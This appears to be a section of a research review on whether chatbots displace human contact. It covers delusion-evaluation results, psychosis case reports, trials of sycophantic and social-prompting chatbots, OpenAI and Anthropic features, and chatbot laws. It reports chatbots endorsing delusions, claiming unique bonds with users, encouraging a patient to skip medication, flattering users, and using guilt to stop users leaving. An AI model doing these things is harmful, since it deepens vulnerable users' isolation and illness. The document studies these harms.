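### How other models answer the same messages

Most of the chatbots identified in these records were versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how other models would have answered the same people in *DelusionEval*. They took 589 conversation excerpts of up to 20 messages each from 18 users. At each user message, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and asked for the next reply. Another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 kinds of behaviour, some harmful and some protective.

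| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed a unique connection with the user | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 1% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 7% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 12% | 37% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 37% | 13% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 25% | 37% |
| Replies in the original conversations | 85% | 51% | 28% |

The middle column is most relevant to isolation, because a user who thinks only the chatbot understands him has a reason to stop confiding in anyone else.

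The last row exaggerates how much models have improved, because the researchers chose stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved in these ways. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same material, it endorsed delusions less than half as often as the original replies had. Compared with this second run, which is a fairer baseline, GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed the delusions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly better, and Grok 4.20 was considerably worse. All four companies have since released newer models.

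Even GPT-5.4 did worse in longer conversations. With 350 more of the earlier messages in its context, it failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. A short safety test would miss this, and people in a delusional spiral tend to have very long conversations.

Another limit of the test could make the models look worse than they are. The conversation always continued from the original chatbot's replies, not the tested model's. A model that questioned the delusion at the start might never have reached the point where the test began. On the other hand, the test left out the memory features of real products, which might carry a delusion from one conversation to the next. It also did not score whether a reply encouraged the user to talk to someone he knew.

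### Radio, television and early withdrawal

Sceptics point out that people had delusions about technology long before chatbots. Some patients believed that the radio or television was sending them messages, and psychiatrists generally concluded that the technology had shaped the content of the delusion but had not caused it. Many of the users in the chat records believed that their chatbot was conscious, which could be a newer delusion of the same kind.

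*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who, after 36 hours without sleep, asked ChatGPT to help her find a digital version of her dead brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but later told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Doctors treated her in hospital for delusions. Three months later, after another period of poor sleep, the delusions about her brother returned, this time largely without encouragement from the chatbot. The second episode suggests that she might have become ill without the chatbot. But Pierre and colleagues also point to the records of her first episode, in which the chatbot took an active part in building the delusion.

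The sceptics' second argument directly challenges the displacement view. Withdrawal from other people is often an early sign of psychosis, so someone may stop seeing friends and start talking to a chatbot all evening because he is already becoming ill. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) also notes that withdrawal from human contact may come before a marked breakdown. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who had already withdrawn from people and believed that online media were sending him coded messages when he was referred to a clinic. He later began to spend most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah, which encouraged him to skip his medication.

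His recovery shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of human contact. His doctors replaced his tablets with long-acting injections, limited his chatbot use and moved his main support to a group that met in person. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions and saw more of other people. Any of these changes could have helped, and the injections may have helped most. The team avoided arguing with him about whether Noah was right. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a friend who simply objects may achieve less than the Bayes calculation suggests.

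A third difficulty is that nobody knows how often this happens. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Shah and Morrin put at 560,000 people. But any group of 800 million people will include many with these illnesses, whether or not chatbots cause harm. The support group had recorded almost 300 cases when Chandra and colleagues wrote, and Moore, Anthis and colleagues mention a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. These counts, which include only cases that someone noticed, may be too low because many doctors don't ask about chatbots, or too high because families may blame a chatbot for an illness that was already developing. To tell whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to know how often delusions begin among similar people who don't use them.

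*The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, concludes that current evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. This is a fair summary of the clinical cases. The chat records make it more likely that some chatbots helped sustain delusions, but neither the records nor the cases show that losing human contact caused separate harm.

### Telling lost contact apart from agreement

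To show that losing contact with other people is harmful in itself, researchers would have to compare people whose chatbots agreed with them equally often but who differed in how much they still talked to others. Clinics for people with early signs of psychosis could recruit patients and ask them every two weeks for a year how firmly they held an unusual belief, how well they had slept, what drugs they had taken, whom they had told about the belief and how those people had responded. Willing patients could also share their chat records.

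If the chatbot's agreement does all the harm, patients with equally agreeable chatbots should become surer of the belief at about the same rate, whether or not they still discuss it with other people. If lost contact also does harm, those who have stopped discussing it should become surer faster. On the displacement view, chatbot use must rise before these conversations stop. If patients usually withdraw first, as the 19-year-old did, their illness may explain both the withdrawal and the chatbot use.

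Researchers could randomly assign patients extra contact, since they can't isolate them. All the patients would receive the usual treatment and the same advice about chatbots. One group would also meet a support worker every week to talk about what they had come to believe, and the worker wouldn't try to argue them out of it. A second group would spend the same time with a support worker playing cards or going for walks, and a third would have no extra meetings. If the first group recovered sooner than the second, the chance to talk a belief over would seem to matter. If those two groups did equally well and better than the third, the benefit would more likely come from company, or from having someone notice when a patient gets worse.

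Even a clear benefit would not prove that losing contact helped cause the delusions, since a treatment can work without replacing whatever was missing. Evidence of a causal role would have to come from the order of events in the first study.

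## Whether design can send people back to one another

Support workers can reach only a few patients, and most people who take personal questions to chatbots will never meet a support worker. A simpler approach would be for chatbots to encourage their users to talk to other people. This could work only if the way companies design chatbots affects how much they replace conversations with friends and family. The replacement may happen whatever the design, because people who can get good advice from a chatbot late at night have much less reason to call a relative.

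Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found some evidence that replacing conversations with people is built into chatbots. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Most participants (84.4%) said they used AI mainly for productivity, but they still described turning to other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. A chatbot can replace a colleague by fixing a spreadsheet, without flattering the user. But the experiment removed AI altogether, so it can't show whether a different kind of chatbot would replace fewer conversations.

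Other experiments suggest that design matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) asked people how comfortable they felt seeking advice from various sources, before and after a week of asking a chatbot. Those who used a standard chatbot or one with a memory became less comfortable asking other people, but those whose chatbot the researchers had personalised using a survey did not. It isn't obvious why a survey should make this difference. Participants as a whole ended the week more comfortable asking a chatbot than a friend or an expert.

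### The same chatbot with different manners

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested the effect of a chatbot's manner by giving one model, GPT-4o, different instructions. In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named someone they would normally ask about it. They then discussed it with either an agreeable or a neutral chatbot. Those who had the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough, and expected to have to work harder to make the person they had named understand it. The differences were small (0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations), but the feeling of having talked enough is what we would expect if the displacement view were right.

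In a longer experiment, researchers assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Over three weeks, each chatbot user had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot's design affects whom people want to ask, though it doesn't show whom they did ask.

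### What the Flourish app asked students to do

A chatbot could also actively suggest things for people to do together. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, tested one such app, Flourish, on 486 students at three American colleges and universities. They randomly assigned some students to use the app for six weeks and the others to a waiting list.

A student using Flourish records how she feels and discusses it with the app's chatbot, Sunnie. Sunnie then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal or going for a walk, or a social one, such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. The app awards badges and sends a weekly summary of her moods. The researchers asked students to use the app at least two days a week.

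Both groups became less lonely during the term, but the students with the app improved faster. Their sense of belonging also rose, while it stayed about the same for students on the waiting list. These effects were small, and depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly. Cachia and colleagues tested many outcomes, and none of the differences in how the groups changed would remain statistically significant after the strictest common correction for multiple tests.

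A waiting list is a weak comparison because students on it know they are getting nothing, while those given a new app know it is meant to help them. That alone could affect how they answer questions about loneliness. The app also gave students a regular activity, and keeping a diary might have helped them as much. Li's supportive chatbot, Sam, was compared with a daily journal and did no better, so Flourish may look more successful partly because it was only compared with a waiting list. Two of the researchers also work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

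Cachia and colleagues suspect that the social activities helped to reduce loneliness, but their trial couldn't separate the effect of these activities from that of the rest of the Sunnie app. A better test would give every student the app but include the social activities for only half of them. The trial also didn't measure whether students consulted anyone about a decision. For example, a student might compliment her roommate every day without asking what the roommate thinks of her plan to drop out.

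### Asking about the person who isn't there

When a user describes a quarrel, the obvious change is to have the chatbot ask for the other person's side. Some of the 17 young Americans Liu and Ishfaq interviewed wanted this. One asked that the chatbot not make the other person "feel like a villain". Another didn't want it to call something a deal-breaker, and said, "let me decide that". A third wanted it to offer several interpretations or ask what she thought. The employee's chatbot could ask how the manager would describe what happened on Tuesday, and whether anyone else saw it.

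Cheng and colleagues suggest that their critical chatbot left users more willing to make amends partly because it mentioned the other person's perspective more often, but the criticism itself could explain the result equally well. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a further experiment with 1,099 people, in which one conversation with an agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did.

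Telling a chatbot to be more balanced may not be enough. In an example from *Beacon* (2025), a user asks whether her partner's failure to commit to plans means he isn't invested in their future. Even with an instruction meant to stop it echoing her feelings, the model preferred a reply that told her she had "every right to be concerned" over one that considered the partner's reasons. Such instructions generally failed in that study but worked much better on the newer models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

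None of these studies checked whether a chatbot's question about the absent person led anyone to ask that person. The employee might answer such a question about her manager entirely from imagination and feel that she had been fair to both sides.

### Suggesting someone to talk to

A chatbot could also tell the employee to speak to her colleague. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to do something similar for users who seem too attached to it. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an example in which a user says he likes talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it easier. The company estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by about 80%, but this figure doesn't measure what users did next. OpenAI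 also estimated that only about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened attachment, so someone like the employee would probably never receive such a reply.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user name one other adult as a trusted contact, if that person agrees. If automated systems detect a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to the contact and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case and may send the contact a short alert that includes none of the chat. OpenAI had earlier considered one-click messages to friends or relatives with suggested wording. A similar feature could help people talk over ordinary decisions, since they often put off calling when they don't know how to begin. But Trusted Contact doesn't cover ordinary decisions, and the announcement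 reports no results.

Research on people in crisis gives some reason to doubt that suggestions are enough. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, cite evidence that programmes to encourage people to seek help improve their attitudes but, on average, not their behaviour. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a simulated user mentioned suicidal thoughts and then refused every suggestion of outside help. All the chatbots recommended help at the start. After that they differed enormously:

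- Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after a single refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten.
- Chatbots that stopped sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support.
- In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner.
- Only 2% of the replies that urged the user to get help asked what was stopping them.

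The last result may also matter most for ordinary advice. If the employee says she doesn't want to ask her colleague, repeating the suggestion won't help much. She may be afraid the colleague will tell the manager, in which case her old friend would be a better choice, but the chatbot can find this out only by asking her.

### Bringing several people into one conversation

If the employee's sister joined the conversation, she could correct the story as the employee told it. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced group chats that let up to 20 friends, family members or coworkers make decisions together with ChatGPT. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted that most users preferred to talk to AI alone.

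Users could no longer create or join group chats from July 9, 2026, because OpenAI wanted a simpler product, as it explained in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. This doesn't prove that the idea was bad, but OpenAI has not said whether people who used group chats consulted each other more. People who open a group chat have already decided to involve someone else, so the feature would do least for those who keep their questions private.

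Sharing a conversation afterwards might suit them better. Several of Liu and Ishfaq's participants liked the idea of choosing chats to send to a therapist. The same could work with a sister, who would then see what the employee had told the chatbot as well as the chatbot's conclusion. Nobody seems to have tested this with friends or relatives. Liu and Ishfaq cite experimental chatbots that help couples confide in each other or loved ones reminisce together, but these are meant to build closeness, not to check beliefs.

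### Training chatbots to agree less

Companies have published more about reducing sycophancy than about any other change in this area. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used software to examine about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their personal lives. It classed Claude's behaviour as sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users argued with Claude, compared with 9% when they didn't, and people argued most about relationships.

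Anthropic then trained new models on invented relationship problems in which the user argues back or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them. To test the result, the company took real conversations in which an older model had flattered the user and made a new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Anthropic says it can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between models. A later Claude model, Fable 5.1, was among the eight that still often gave in to pressure in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests.

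Anthropic also found that 22% of people mentioned looking for support elsewhere, including from friends, family, professionals and websites. It acknowledges that it can't tell from chat records whom people would have asked without Claude. Training can make a chatbot less agreeable, and the three-week experiment suggests that people who use a less agreeable chatbot keep a slightly stronger preference for friends and family. No one has followed users of an ordinary chatbot through such a change to see whether they consult people more.

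### Reminders and laws

New York and California have both passed laws on companion chatbots. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the New York law covers systems that simulate a human relationship through sustained, personalised conversation, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The table lists both states' requirements for notices and crisis response. New York's notices come from New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) and its crisis rules from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, while both sets of California rules come from California Legislature's *CA SB243*.

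| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to crisis services | Yes | Yes |
| Regular reminder that the chatbot isn't human | All users, at the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours | Users known to be minors, every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | Not required | Users known to be minors, every three hours |

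An earlier draft of the California bill went further. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would have required companies to remind all users that the chatbot wasn't human and to take reasonable steps to stop it from encouraging people to use it more.

Neither law requires a chatbot to suggest that someone discuss an ordinary decision with a friend. Reminders that the adviser is a machine are unlikely to have this effect by themselves, since advice labelled as human and advice labelled as AI influenced people about equally in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. A break reminder after three hours would also come too late for the employee, who needs only ten minutes to settle the question. ChatGPT has a break reminder too, and OpenAI's published picture of it shows a button marked "Keep chatting". The company's page gives no evidence that people who stop chatting go and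 talk to anyone.

California also requires companies to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots make, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. These reports will show how often chatbots recommend help, but not how many people get it.

Shi and colleagues argue that laws limited to companion apps miss most of the problem, because their participants' preferences shifted after a month with ordinary ChatGPT. They want companies to warn new users that regular use may change whom they turn to for support. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, also recommends covering all chatbots. It suggests making them less agreeable by default and requiring companies to let users leave without obstruction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit that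 found such obstruction in five of six major companion apps, which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt and kept people talking for longer. If a few words can prolong a conversation, displacement must depend partly on features that not all chatbots share.

JCOTS reports that sixteen American states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, but it found little evidence that particular design features cause emotional or social harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway, because waiting for proof delayed rules on social media. That argument is reasonable for measures to prevent suicide but weaker for break reminders, which could lead legislators to think they have dealt with chatbots displacing friends and family.

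### Whether people would use such a chatbot

A chatbot that questions its users and sends them to other people may lose them to one that doesn't. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. When they chose one to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. The researchers conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style probably won't solve the problem.

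This is a serious difficulty for any company that acts alone, but almost half of the participants chose one of the less agreeable chatbots. Some of Liu and Ishfaq's participants wanted a chatbot that would gradually make itself unnecessary. One compared this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle, and another thought the chatbot should stop answering if she kept asking the same question. They were designing an ideal chatbot for a researcher, though, and might feel differently if a real one refused to answer them. Flourish also had trouble keeping students' attention. Only 43% used it as often as the researchers had asked throughout the trial, although everyone received course credit for completing the surveys.

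### When the family is hostile

Sending people back to their families can also harm them. A gay teenager whose parents would throw him out if they knew has good reason to ask a chatbot first, and suggesting that he talk to his parents could be dangerous. The same is true for a woman whose husband reads her messages. Following the suggestion could do either of them far more harm than another evening with a chatbot.

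OpenAI's features handle this risk better for adults than for teenagers. Adults choose their own Trusted Contact, who can be a friend, and can change that choice later. When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may receive an alert if the teenager shows signs of acute distress, and in some cases the parent will be the cause of that distress. A chatbot that keeps repeating a referral without asking why the user refuses it, as the most persistent ones did in Nepal and colleagues' tests, could also direct users to the person causing their distress.

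The risk is a reason to let users decide whom to approach, as Liu and Ishfaq recommend, but chatbots can still suggest other people. The teenager might have an aunt, a teacher or a friend's mother he could safely tell. A chatbot could ask him who has reacted well to difficult news before, and what would happen if the conversation went badly. It would still rely on his account of his family, which may be too gloomy. But he knows his parents and the chatbot doesn't, so it should not press him to tell them.
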